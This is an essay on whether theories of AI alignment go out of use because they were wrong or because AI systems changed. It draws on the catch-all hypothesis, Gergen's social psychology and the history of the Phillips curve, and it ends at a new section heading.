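# When theories of AI are replaced because the AI systems changed, and when because they were wrong

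## What it means for a framework to fall by error or by change

A map of a river valley can go out of use because the surveyor drew it wrongly or because the river moved. The walker gets lost either way, but the cause matters to someone deciding how far to trust the surveyor's other maps. Bad drawing is a reason to doubt everything the surveyor made by the same method. If the river moved, the surveyor isn't at fault, but there is reason to check the date on any map of a valley where rivers wander.

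Theories about artificial intelligence go out of use because they were wrong or because AI systems changed, and it is often hard to tell which. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Since the mid-2010s, its researchers have used several general pictures of what an advanced AI system is like, and they have dropped some of these or given them less weight. Over the same years, engineers twice changed the main kind of system they built. So when alignment researchers stopped using a theory, it may have been false, or it may have been a good theory of systems that no longer mattered much.

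### Error, change, and errors that a change exposes

A *framework* is a set of concepts and claims that people use to explain and predict how a class of systems behaves. Its *target system* is the kind of system it is about, and its *scope* is the range of systems and conditions for which its proponents claim it holds. *Turnover* happens when a framework's users replace or abandon it.

*Turnover by error* occurs when a framework is replaced because it was wrong about its target systems. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly released, because no such substance exists, and none existed even while the theory was successful. *Turnover by change* occurs when a framework is replaced because the systems under study gave way to others that it does not apply to. Railways stopped consulting their manuals for maintaining steam locomotives because they bought diesels,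 although the manuals are as accurate as they ever were.

In some cases between these two, a change reveals an error that was there all along. Suppose the river shifts and floods a field that the map shows as standing ten metres above the water. The field is as high as it always was, but the surveyor got its height wrong, and nobody had a reason to check while the river ran elsewhere. For a real example from physics, Magnus (2009) points out in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* that in 1785 every observation concerned objects so slow that the effects of relativity were negligible. Physicists of the time could not have shown which rule for converting measurements between moving observers was right, the Galilean rule or the Lorentz rule of special relativity. The Galilean rule failed when later physicists studied much faster things, but it had always been very slightly false,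 even for carriages and cannonballs.

Whether such a case counts as error or change depends on the scope claimed for the framework. The physicists of 1785 did not limit their mechanics to low speeds, so its failure at high speeds was an error. If they had claimed only to describe slow bodies to within the accuracy of their instruments, they would have had nothing to retract. Few people define a framework's scope that carefully, and its supporters can narrow the scope after the fact, so real cases take some work to sort.

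### The catch-all hypothesis

Whether a framework fell by error or by change matters to Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. Suppose a field has three theories of some phenomenon, A, B and C, and a researcher gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 belongs to the *catch-all hypothesis* that every theory proposed so far is false. A researcher who left it out would have to scale the other three probabilities up to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 so that they sum to one, and would thereby become certain that one of the three theories is true.

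The usual reference for the idea is a 1970 essay by the philosopher Abner Shimony. As Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) recount in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Shimony wanted Bayesian reasoners to work with a limited list of "seriously proposed" hypotheses, which grows as people propose new ones. The catch-all covers whatever is not yet on the list. When someone thinks of a new theory, its probability can come out of the catch-all's share, though philosophers disagree about the exact rule.

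The size of that share limits how much anyone can trust the best available theory. If experiments refute B and C outright but have no bearing on theories nobody has thought of, the probability assigned to B and C passes to A and the catch-all in proportion to what each already had. A's probability rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, and ruling out known rivals cannot raise it further. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the general formula for this limit as the theory's probability divided by the sum of its own probability and the catch-all's. If the researcher believes that there is probably an *unconceived alternative*, a serious rival theory that nobody has yet thought of, at least as plausible as A, the catch-all should start with about as much probability as A, and the limit drops to about one half.

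It is hard to say where the 0.2 comes from. The statistician G.A. Barnard raised a version of this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion that first appeared in 1962 and is reprinted in the blog post *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Savage held that any list of hypotheses can be completed by adding "something else", whose probability is usually very small. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" is too indefinite to yield predictions, and without predictions there is no ordinary way for evidence to raise or lower its probability. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called that probability ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

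Savage granted that a list of hypotheses can hide alternatives. Asking for the melting point of californium assumes that californium melts, when it might pass straight from solid to gas. Asking what goal an AI system has likewise assumes that it has one. The catch-all hypothesis must also cover cases where the question rests on a false assumption.

If experiments on the phenomenon can't settle how probable the catch-all is, the obvious place to look is the field's track record. Shimony also came to rely on track records, in his case to decide which hypotheses deserve a place on the list. In *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, he suggests that most researchers already have a rough criterion, by which a proposal is serious if it arises in circumstances that have favoured good hypotheses in the past.

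### The argument from history

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the track record of science to argue against scientific realists, who inferred that the theories of the mature sciences must be at least approximately true, since otherwise their success would be a miracle. He listed a dozen theories that succeeded in their day but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. The optical aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, is the hardest example for a realist to dismiss, because the wave theory of the aether theorist Fresnel led to a surprising and successful prediction. It implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, and physicists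 found the spot when they tested it.

Laudan argued that a theory's success does not justify believing that it is approximately true. The pessimistic induction goes further and concludes that current theories, too, will be abandoned sooner or later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. A Bayesian who accepts this should assign a high probability to the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the theories under consideration is true.

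The philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted the argument from theories to the people who make them, first in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), then at length in a 2006 book. Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out all but one of the plausible explanations they have considered. This works only if they have considered all the plausible ones, and Stanford argues that they typically have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives mechanics as an example. The evidence available in turn to Aristotelians, Cartesians and Newtonians also supported the theories that would later displace theirs, which none of them had thought of. The book's detailed cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. In one, which Ruhmkorff describes in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), Darwin supposed that the features of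 parents directly cause the matching features of their offspring, and did not consider that some inherited material might cause both.

Ruhmkorff doubts that such cases show what Stanford needs. They all concern theories that scientists later discarded, so it is unsurprising that the replacements were new. Ruhmkorff compares the exercise to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to confirm that a place has none. A collection of abandoned AI alignment frameworks has the same problem, since it leaves out any that survived. It is also unclear what to count. Magnus observes that Laudan's kind of argument generalizes over theories and Stanford's over scientists, and that scientists can be counted, while there is no settled way to tell where one theory ends and the next begins.

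Both arguments assume that the subject matter stayed the same while theories about it changed. Light behaved in 1830 as it does now, which is why later physicists could show that the aether theorists had been wrong about it. Stanford's argument also requires that evidence already available at the time supported the missing alternative, and evidence about one kind of thing seldom supports a theory about another kind that nobody has built yet. Cases where theories were replaced because their subject changed therefore don't support the premise of either argument. The steam manual, for example, is not a false theory, and its writers did not overlook a better account of steam engines.

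Some sciences study things that change. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) called the people whom the human sciences classify "moving targets" because investigating them changes them, until they are no longer quite the kind of people the investigators set out to describe. Tsou (2025), in a critical study of Hacking's account, contrasts this with the classification of quarks, electrons and sulfur, where no such feedback occurs. AI systems change simply because engineers keep replacing them.

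### Three kinds of AI system

The *reinforcement-learning (RL) agents* of the 2010s learned by trial and error to take actions that earned a numerical reward, without first learning from text. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a video game, and selects an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, perhaps the change in the score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the agent's neural network so that it favours actions that lead to more total reward. After millions of steps the agent may play very well, though usually only at the games it trained on. DeepMind's Atari players of 2013 worked this way, as did its AlphaZero of 2017, which added a search procedure and mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. From about 2015 to 2020, the concrete systems that alignment researchers discussed were usually of this kind.

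Engineers first train a *language model* on an enormous quantity of writing. In this stage, called *pretraining*, the training procedure adjusts a neural network to give a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next at each position in the text. The network doesn't play a game or act in an environment. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document, from a recipe to a court ruling. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and usually apply reinforcement learning with a reward based on people's judgements of its answers. This reinforcement learning comes after the network has already learned a great deal from human writing. OpenAI's GPT-3 drew alignment researchers towards language models in 2020, and these models dominated the discussion from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 until about 2024.

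A *language-model agent* is a language model that uses tools to work through multi-step tasks. Software gives the model a task, and the model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a program. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This sometimes continues for hours. Developers often prepare models for this work with heavy reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. These agents became central to alignment discussion around 2025 and have remained so.

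A language-model agent is pretrained like the chat assistant, then trained by much the same method as the Atari player. So a framework that researchers set aside when language models arrived may apply again, at least in part, to these agents.

### What a change of systems should do to confidence

Suppose a researcher is weighing three theories of how present-day language-model agents behave, and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the catch-all hypothesis that all three are wrong. The researcher then learns that the field has dropped most of the frameworks it held ten years ago. If those frameworks were wrong about RL agents, the arguments from history apply, however strong or weak those are, and 0.2 may be too low. But if the field dropped them because the systems it studies changed, how much should that raise the probability that today's theories are all wrong?

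A theory replaced because AI systems changed may still have been right about the older systems, just as a steam engine manual can be right about steam engines. But people seldom want a theory of this year's agents only. They want to know how next year's will behave, and for that purpose a theory that will soon stop applying may be no more useful than a false one. Some of the changes may also have exposed mistakes about the older systems that nobody had had reason to look for.

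## Social psychology in the 1970s and the claim that its theories expire

Social psychologists study how people influence one another, for instance when they conform, obey or change their minds. By the early 1970s they had run laboratory experiments for decades, expecting the results to add up to general laws of behaviour. In *Social Psychology As History*, Gergen (1973) argued that the results would not do so, because the behaviour itself kept changing. He thought social psychologists used scientific methods but produced theories that mostly described their own period. If he was right, the field's abandoned theories had mostly gone out of date rather than been wrong from the start.

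### Gergen's argument

Gergen recalls in *Social Psychology as Social Construction* that his doubts began with one of his own experiments. A graduate student interviewed college sophomores and asked them to evaluate themselves. With one group, the interviewer subtly agreed whenever a student made a favourable remark about herself, and stayed silent or disagreed when she made an unfavourable one. These students rated themselves more and more highly during the interview, and they still scored above a control group on a private test afterwards. Gergen told another group that the interviewer was only practising interview techniques. He expected approval to have little effect on students who thought it insincere, and the results confirmed this.

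He then realized that none of the approval was sincere, since he had arranged all of it. The result depended on how the students interpreted the approval, and interpretations change over time. Sixteenth-century observers saw melancholy everywhere, and people in the early twentieth century had "nervous breakdowns", which later generations seldom reported. Perhaps the experiment had shown only how American students of the 1960s responded to compliments.

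In his 1973 article, Gergen turned this worry into a general argument. Physical events repeat, so a chemist who heats a compound in 1970 gets the same result as one who did so in 1870, and findings accumulate. But social behaviour, he argued, depends largely on dispositions that people acquire from their culture, and a theory that assumes those dispositions fails when the culture changes them. His example was protest against the Vietnam War. As Berg reports it in *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology* (1979), the variables that predicted protest early in the war differed sharply from those that predicted it later, so a psychologist who had correctly identified the early predictors could still have been wrong about later protesters.

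Gergen added that publishing a theory changes the people it describes. Theories contain hints about how one ought to behave. Research on conformity, for example, tends to make conformity look bad, so readers may try to conform less. People who know a theory can also choose to act differently, as when a shopper recognizes a sales technique and ignores it. And people who prize their individuality may act differently just to avoid being predictable. Gergen observed that psychologists could keep their principles valid by hiding them from everyone but an elite. Experimenters already do this on a small scale when they hide the purpose of an experiment from its subjects.

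### Cronbach's half-lives

Two years later the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach made a similar claim, "Generalizations decay", in a passage that *Why Bother with Experiments?* (Hogarth, 1985) quotes at length. According to Cronbach, a conclusion at first describes the situation well, later explains little of the variation in people's behaviour, and in the end is "only valid as history". He spoke of a proposition's half-life, borrowing the term for the time it takes half of a quantity of radioactive atoms to decay. Propositions about electrons have a long half-life because physicists can treat the processes they study as steady, but social behaviour is seldom isolated enough for that. Cronbach thought that the more open a system is to outside influences, the shorter the half-life of the relations within it is likely to be.

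If education accounted for 20 per cent of the differences in some attitude in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1980, the finding would have had a half-life of twenty years. Unlike radioactive atoms, though, social regularities need not decay at a fixed rate. One might hold for thirty years and then vanish during a war.

Cronbach advised researchers to describe an effect afresh in each new setting and to generalize late. Hogarth, who studied how people make decisions, thought that early generalizations were still useful as working hypotheses. He also gave a second reason why they decay: researchers reason backwards from an effect to its cause and often pick the wrong one. They may miss a condition that was present every time they looked, just as someone who has only struck matches in air might not think to mention oxygen. For example, prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between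 gambles, predicts certain departures from the standard theory of rational choice when the payoffs are small. Hogarth knew of two unpublished studies in which that prediction failed, and a change in human nature would not plausibly explain those failures.

So "decay" can mean either that a generalization was wrong from the start or that the behaviour it described has changed, and the decline in accuracy looks the same in both cases. *Is generalization decay a fundamental law of psychology?* (2024) suggests treating decay as a law-like feature of human behaviour, because all the behavioural data so far come from a very short period of human history. But if some generalizations decayed because psychologists had misidentified causes, the law would partly describe psychologists' mistakes. It would also be a generalization from the same short period. Berg had already raised this difficulty with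 Gergen's side, asking how they knew that their own view of knowledge didn't also belong to its period.

### Change that a theory causes

The predictors of protest would presumably have shifted even if no psychologist had studied protest, because the war and the public's view of it were changing anyway. The other kind of change that Gergen described happens only if people hear of the theory, directly or through doctors, teachers and television. Manis (1975), in *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, thought that Gergen relied too heavily on this second kind of change, and on people's supposed need to prove themselves free and unique. That criticism seems fair for most laboratory findings, since few people ever learn of them, but it doesn't affect the argument that predictors shift as circumstances change.

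Psychiatric diagnoses are different, because the people they describe do hear of them. Hacking uses the term *looping effect* for the way a classification changes the people it describes, making them moving targets. His example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared in which one person seemed to have two or three personalities. Psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis, talk shows took it up, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. Within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities, a large number had become part of the standard picture of the condition, and therapists were working to draw out more. In 1986 Hacking wrote confidently that there could never be "split bars" for people with multiple personality, like gay bars for gay people, but in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition and stopped expecting patients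 to arrive with a set of distinct personalities, and patients stopped doing so.

This story involves both change and error. Patients in 1985 behaved in ways that patients in 1955 had not, so an accurate description of either group would have misdescribed the other. But therapists also believed that childhood sexual abuse caused the condition and that patients had repressed the memories. Hacking regards that explanation as crude, and his account suggests that it was never well founded. Patients who learned of the supposed cause "obligingly retrieved the memories", which seemed to confirm it.

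Hogarth retells a grimmer example from the physician Lewis Thomas. A celebrated New York doctor of the early twentieth century believed he could detect typhoid before other signs appeared by feeling patients' tongues. He went from bed to bed, and about a week later the patients had typhoid because his hands had carried it to them. A theory's effects on the people it describes can therefore make a false theory look true, as well as make a true one go out of date. Economists worry about a related problem, the Lucas critique, in which people adjust their behaviour when a government changes its policy. Language models may raise another, since text written by and about earlier models ends up in the training data of later ones.

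Hacking held that classifications of people have to be revised constantly. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that this does not follow from the fact that people respond to being classified. A diagnosis of depression will change how someone feels and acts, yet persistent sadness may remain a good criterion for the diagnosis. A classification needs revising only if a significant number of people change in the same direction, and in a way that affects what the classification means. Tsou accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking suggests.

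Tsou's clearest counterexamples are conditions with a known biological basis. Infants with phenylketonuria (PKU) inherit an inability to make an enzyme, and doctors treat them with a diet low in the substance that enzyme would break down. The diagnosis changes what the family eats but doesn't restore the enzyme, so the prediction that the diet will help remains correct. Tsou extends the argument to introversion and schizophrenia. The biology there is less settled, as he concedes for schizophrenia, so the case for stability is weaker.

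### Findings that vary and processes that stay the same

Barry Schlenker, who defended general theory in replies of 1974 and 1976, made the same kind of argument about social psychology as a whole. According to Berg, Schlenker objected that Gergen had chosen his examples at the wrong level of abstraction. The predictors of protest in a particular year are specific findings that one would expect to vary, and a theory should explain why they do. Schlenker's candidates for lasting regularities included social comparison (people judging themselves against others), the principles of exchange theory (which treats social life as a trade in rewards and costs), and behaviour patterns that humans share with other animals. Manis tentatively suggested that relatively stable processes operate on an endless variety of social contents. For instance, children in Cardiff and Chennai grow up speaking different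 languages, but that is no evidence that they learn language through different processes.

Gergen later called this the most powerful attack on his thesis and admitted that he could not be certain it was wrong. At the time, he replied in *Social Psychology, Science And History* (1976) that general theories are good at explaining behaviour after the event but poor at predicting it. Social life is so complicated that a determined theorist can find support for almost any regularity.

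The theory of cognitive dissonance illustrates his point. It holds that people are uncomfortable holding inconsistent beliefs and try to reduce the discomfort. In the textbook example, a smoker who knows that smoking causes cancer plays down the evidence. But Berg points out that "smoking causes cancer" and "I smoke" conflict only for someone who thinks that people ought not to damage their health. A smoker who thinks he is free to neglect his health has no inconsistency to resolve. The general theory may be timeless, but to predict who will be uncomfortable, a psychologist must know what the people being studied count as inconsistent, and that knowledge goes out of date.

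Schlenker proposed to write those local facts into the theory, in the form "if the circumstances are such and such, then people will do this". Gergen answered that a theory becomes untestable if psychologists keep adding such qualifications. In 1979, Berg showed why with an invented case. Suppose that in 1965 researchers find educated people less authoritarian than others, and that by 1985 the difference has gone. A defender of the original finding can say that education reduces authoritarianism under the conditions of 1965 but not under those of 1985. This assumes that both findings were correct. The 1965 result might have been spurious, produced by something else about the period. Or education might still reduce authoritarianism in 1985, while some other influence hides the effect. If "historical conditions" can explain away every conflicting result, no later study can show that an earlier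 one was wrong.

A further reply to Gergen, *Is Social Psychology Really Different?*, correctly points out that scientists in every field have this trouble. A test in physics also rests on assumptions about local conditions and measuring instruments, so an unwelcome result need not be the theory's fault. But a physicist who blames the thermometer can check it, while a clause that contains only a date gives researchers nothing to check. The clause in Berg's example becomes testable once it names a condition that researchers can look for separately. Perhaps less educated people had heard that psychologists thought them authoritarian, took offence, and changed their answers. In that case, the old difference should persist among people who never heard of the research. If it has disappeared among them too, this explanation is wrong.

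Gergen was right that many of his field's findings were dated, and that qualifying a theory without limit protects it only by removing its content. He did not show that every theory of social behaviour must expire. Berg thinks nobody could settle that question even in principle, because a process that has never varied might vary tomorrow, and any amount of variation might follow an undiscovered pattern. Schlenker and Manis could reasonably say that stable processes might underlie changing behaviour. But they needed a process that researchers could identify independently of the behaviour it was meant to explain, as doctors can identify the missing enzyme in PKU, and "people compare themselves with others" falls well short of that.

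The dispute was hard to settle partly because one finding can be stated at several levels of generality. Suppose that religious pacifism predicted protest in 1965 but not in 1970, when fear of the draft did. If a psychologist wrote in 1965 that religious pacifists were at that time the American students most likely to protest, the claim is still true of 1965, though it is no longer useful for prediction. If the psychologist wrote that religious pacifists are the people most likely to protest against a war in any time or place, the claim was false from the start, and the events of 1970 made the error visible. The claim that people protest when a war offends something they care about fits both years, but it is so general that it would fit almost any evidence.

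Psychologists seldom made clear whether a finding described only the people tested or stated a law of human nature. "People are risk averse", one of Hogarth's examples of a decaying generalization, could be read either way. Someone counting past failures to estimate the catch-all probability will find many if such sentences are laws, and far fewer if they are reports on the people tested. How psychologists used a finding is better evidence of what they meant than how they worded it. Anyone who used the 1965 result to forecast the protests of 1970 was treating it as more than a report on 1965, so the failed forecast counts as an error.

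## The Phillips curve and the change that exposed a mistake

In the 1960s, economists widely used a relation between unemployment and inflation, the yearly rise in prices. A version of it had fitted British data for most of a century, but it broke down in the 1970s. Two critics had predicted that it would fail and explained why.

### A curve from Victorian wages

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, reasoned that wages are the price of labour and should behave like other prices. Employers outbid one another for staff when unemployment is low, so wages rise quickly. Wages fall when unemployment is high, but slowly, because workers resist cuts. A graph of wage growth against unemployment should therefore drop steeply at first and then flatten out.

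Phillips fitted such a curve to British figures for 1861 to 1913:

y = 9.638x^(−1.394) − 0.9

Here x is the percentage of workers unemployed and y is the percentage by which wages grow in a year. At 2 per cent unemployment the formula gives wage growth of about 2.8 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent it gives roughly zero. Phillips then compared the old curve with later years without refitting it. Between 1925 and 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, while the curve gives a fall of 0.56 per cent. In 1956 wages rose by 7.9 per cent, and the curve gives 8.0 per cent. Few relations between two economic quantities have held up so well for so long, although the 1956 match is a little less impressive than it looks because it depends on a seven-month delay between unemployment and wages that Phillips introduced after seeing the post-war data.

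Phillips considered whether rising prices push wages up. He thought this happened only when import prices jumped, as in wartime. At other times, he reasoned, employers competing for workers would already have raised wages by as much. He left out what happens when people expect prices to keep rising.

### The menu

Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for the same pattern in the United States and found a much messier one. They found a rough curve when they left out the 1930s and the early years of the First World War, and it seemed to have shifted upwards since the 1940s. They converted wage growth into price growth by allowing for rising productivity, and marked two points on the resulting curve. Keeping prices stable would mean about 5.5 per cent unemployment, and reducing unemployment to 3 per cent would mean inflation of about 4.5 per cent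 a year. They labelled the graph a "menu of choice".

Samuelson and Solow also warned that their menu of inflation and unemployment rates was good only for the next few years, because policy might shift it. A period of high unemployment might teach people to expect less inflation, which would improve the tradeoff, or it might leave some workers permanently unemployable, which would worsen it. The two economists had no evidence to decide between these possibilities.

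Historians disagree about how many economists ignored the warning. Humphrey (1986) says economists widely read the curve as a stable and enduring trade-off. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, denies that Samuelson and Solow presented it that way, and *Friedman's Nobel Lecture and the Phillips Curve Myth* argues that almost nobody made the mistake. But Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), reports that the big statistical models of the economy had contained a lasting trade-off since 1955. Economists tested most of these models, and all those tested implied that permanently higher inflation would change average unemployment. So the trade-off was built into the tools that governments' advisers used, whether or not the advisers believed in it.

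### What happens once people expect inflation

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman objected that workers and employers care about what a wage will buy. Friedman's Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), explains how inflation can lower unemployment for a while. Suppose spending rises unexpectedly. A shoemaker sees the price of shoes go up, takes this for extra demand for shoes, and offers higher wages to hire more staff. Workers see the higher wages but haven't yet noticed that everything else costs more too. Both sides think they are getting a good deal, so employment rises. When they realize that all prices have gone up, the reason for the extra employment disappears. If everyone had expected the price rises, they would have written them into their contracts and employment would not have changed.

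In its simplest form, with a straight line in place of Phillips's curve, the old relation is

inflation = a − b × unemployment

and the version with expectations is

inflation = expected inflation − b × (unemployment − n).

The number n is what Friedman called the *natural rate* of unemployment, at which inflation turns out to be what people expected.

Suppose that b = 1, n = 5, and for decades people have expected inflation of 1 per cent. The second equation reduces to inflation = 6 − unemployment. An economist who has never thought about expectations will find that this line fits the data perfectly. The government now decides to hold unemployment at 3 per cent and accept 3 per cent inflation. Suppose also that people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's.

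| Year | Expected inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Inflation according to the old line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the first year the policy works as promised. After that, inflation rises by two percentage points a year as long as the government holds unemployment at 3 per cent. In year 4 the government abandons the policy and unemployment returns to 5 per cent, but inflation is now 7 per cent instead of the 1 per cent given by the old line. Inflation and unemployment are both higher than in year 1, although b and n have not changed.

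Something similar happened in the United States. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in 1969 to 4.9 per cent in 1970 while inflation stayed above 5 per cent, and in 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent with inflation at about 9. Commentators called the combination stagflation. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 came too late to explain 1970. It surely made matters worse afterwards, and a defender of the original curve could blame it for the later figures, since Phillips had made an exception for surges in import prices.

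Some of the trouble came from ordinary change in the economy. Friedman thought that the natural rate had risen because more women, teenagers and part-time workers, who moved between jobs more often, had joined the labour force, and because unemployment insurance had become more generous. In the example, n would rise from 5 to 6, and a forecaster who handled expectations correctly but kept the old n would also have been wrong. Friedman named causes that others could look for in employment records. Without such causes, saying that the natural rate had moved could excuse any failed forecast, like the "historical conditions" in Berg's example, because nobody observes the rate directly.

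### The Lucas critique

Lucas generalized the point about expectations in an argument called the *Lucas critique*. A statistical model of the economy consists of equations containing numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by putting each one into the model and keeping those numbers fixed. But the numbers summarize decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy and people understand it, they will decide differently, and the old numbers will no longer describe their decisions.

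*Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017) retells Sargent's example from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball far enough, and if the first three fail, it often punts (kicks the ball away) on the fourth. If the league cut the number of downs to three, teams would start punting on the third, and a statistician relying on decades of accurate records would not have predicted the change.

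Lucas also tried to work out how large such errors might be. Earlier researchers had estimated how much a tax credit encourages firms to invest by assuming that firms regard any tax change as permanent. But governments use these credits against recessions because a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy machinery now. Lucas calculated that if firms knew the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, its effect could be about four and a half times the standard estimate. His model was simplified, and he expected a more realistic one to give a somewhat smaller figure.

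Unlike the Galilean rule, which was slightly false all along, the line in the worked example is exactly right about every year before the government acts on it. Lucas was explicit that his complaint did not depend on the models having misdescribed the economy before a policy change. He thought the true relations themselves would be different afterwards. Phillips's curve therefore didn't need retracting as a description of Britain from 1861 to 1957, and it failed later because the economy changed. But people who used the curve as a menu of policy options were also predicting what would happen if a government chose one. That prediction was already false in 1960, before anyone had tried it, for the same reason that the statistician's forecast about punting would be wrong before the league changed any rule.

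The mistake was hard to see because expectations of inflation had barely changed. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) points out that under the gold standard, which tied the value of money to gold, people could expect inflation to average about zero over the long run. The gold standard weakened from the 1930s and ended in 1971. Its end removed the condition that had kept the curve stable, which exposed the mistake of treating the curve as fixed.

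Forecasters' habits had hinted at the problem. Lucas noticed that they seldom checked their equations against data from before 1947, and that they adjusted the constants whenever recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. These habits were sensible, but they suggested that the supposedly fixed numbers in the equations kept drifting. Since the habits kept short-term forecasts accurate, that accuracy was no evidence that the menu of inflation and unemployment rates was sound.

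### Predicting the breakdown in advance

By the late 1970s the curve had failed and the reason was widely understood, but Phelps and Friedman had explained it while the curve still seemed to work. Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, argued that the curve would shift up by the full amount of any inflation people came to expect. He added in a footnote that existing studies had missed this because they had probably averaged several curves belonging to different expected rates of inflation, which had "varied only over a small range". Friedman made a similar argument in an address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, quotes Friedman's claim that a central bank could hold unemployment at 3 per cent only by accelerating inflation.

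An explanation offered after a theory fails deserves little credit, because people can choose whichever one fits. In 1975 an economist could have blamed oil or trade unions, or said that the economy had changed, and any of these would have fit the figures. Phelps and Friedman made their argument before those figures existed. Samuelson and Solow had mentioned expectations seven years earlier than that, but they deserve less credit because they said the curve might move either way.

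An advance prediction does not by itself show that a framework was wrong. A railwayman who saw the order book for diesels could have predicted that the steam manual would go out of use, but that would not have made the manual any less accurate. Whether a prediction reveals a mistake depends on what it was based on. Friedman and Phelps did not need to forecast that workers would change. They started from something they believed was already true of workers, that people bargain over what their wages will buy, and worked out what would follow if inflation persisted. When it did follow, that was evidence that the menu had left out something present all along.

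Friedman's prediction counts as evidence even if, as *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* contends, his main aim was not to attack the Phillips curve but to argue that central banks should follow rules.

The first tests partly contradicted Friedman. Hall and Sargent recount that Robert Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon added expected inflation to the equation between 1968 and 1970 and found that the curve shifted by less than the full amount of expected inflation, which would leave a smaller but lasting trade-off. Their tests assumed that people expect past inflation to continue in full. Lucas and Sargent replied that inflation in those years had tended to fall back after a rise, so sensible people would have expected it to do so again, and the tests would have found a partial shift even if Friedman was entirely right. Better evidence came in 1973, when Lucas compared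 countries and found that those with high inflation did not have lower unemployment. With such a comparison, economists can find this kind of error without waiting for any one country to change its policy.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

The Lucas critique is that relations may break when policy changes, which leaves open how often they do. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested whether the coefficients in an equation for how much money people in Britain choose to hold stayed constant when the behaviour of the variables that feed into it changed. The coefficients did stay constant, and Ericsson and Irons cite many other studies with the same result.

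This is good evidence against assuming that every economic relation breaks when policy does. But it doesn't show that policymakers can rely on a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, since the demand for money might be stable even if that trade-off is not. Building expectations into a model doesn't guarantee that it will last, either. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some models with forward-looking households and firms may be less stable than older models that lacked forward-looking behavior and fitted the data better.

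In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, and unemployment rose steeply while inflation plunged. After 1990, swings in unemployment hardly moved inflation. Nakamura (2022) sets out two explanations. One is that the Phillips curve was steep in Volcker's day and has since flattened, which would mean the relation itself changed. The other is that the curve was always fairly flat, and inflation fell under Volcker because people came to expect less of it. National figures can't easily separate the two, because expectations and unemployment moved at the same time. The most informative recent evidence comes from comparing American states.

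States make the comparison cleaner because they share a central bank, so long-run inflation expectations should be much the same in Texas as in Illinois. If Texas goes into recession and Illinois doesn't, the resulting gap between their inflation rates reflects the slope of the curve, the b of the worked example. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, using state price indexes going back to 1978. They found that the slope was already small in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since. By their estimate, most of Volcker's success came from changed expectations about long-run monetary policy.

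That favours the view that the original curve lacked a variable over the view that the economy keeps producing new curves. With expectations included, roughly the same slope fits both the turmoil of the early 1980s and the calm that followed. However, the estimates don't go back to the 1960s, so they can't show that the same equation would have worked for Samuelson and Solow. They also end before the inflation of 2021 and 2022, when the American labour shortage was much worse than in most of the years the study covers. Phillips's own curve was steepest where labour was scarcest, so a slope estimated mostly from years when workers were easier to find may be too low for a severe shortage.

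## Two ideas dropped while the systems stayed the same

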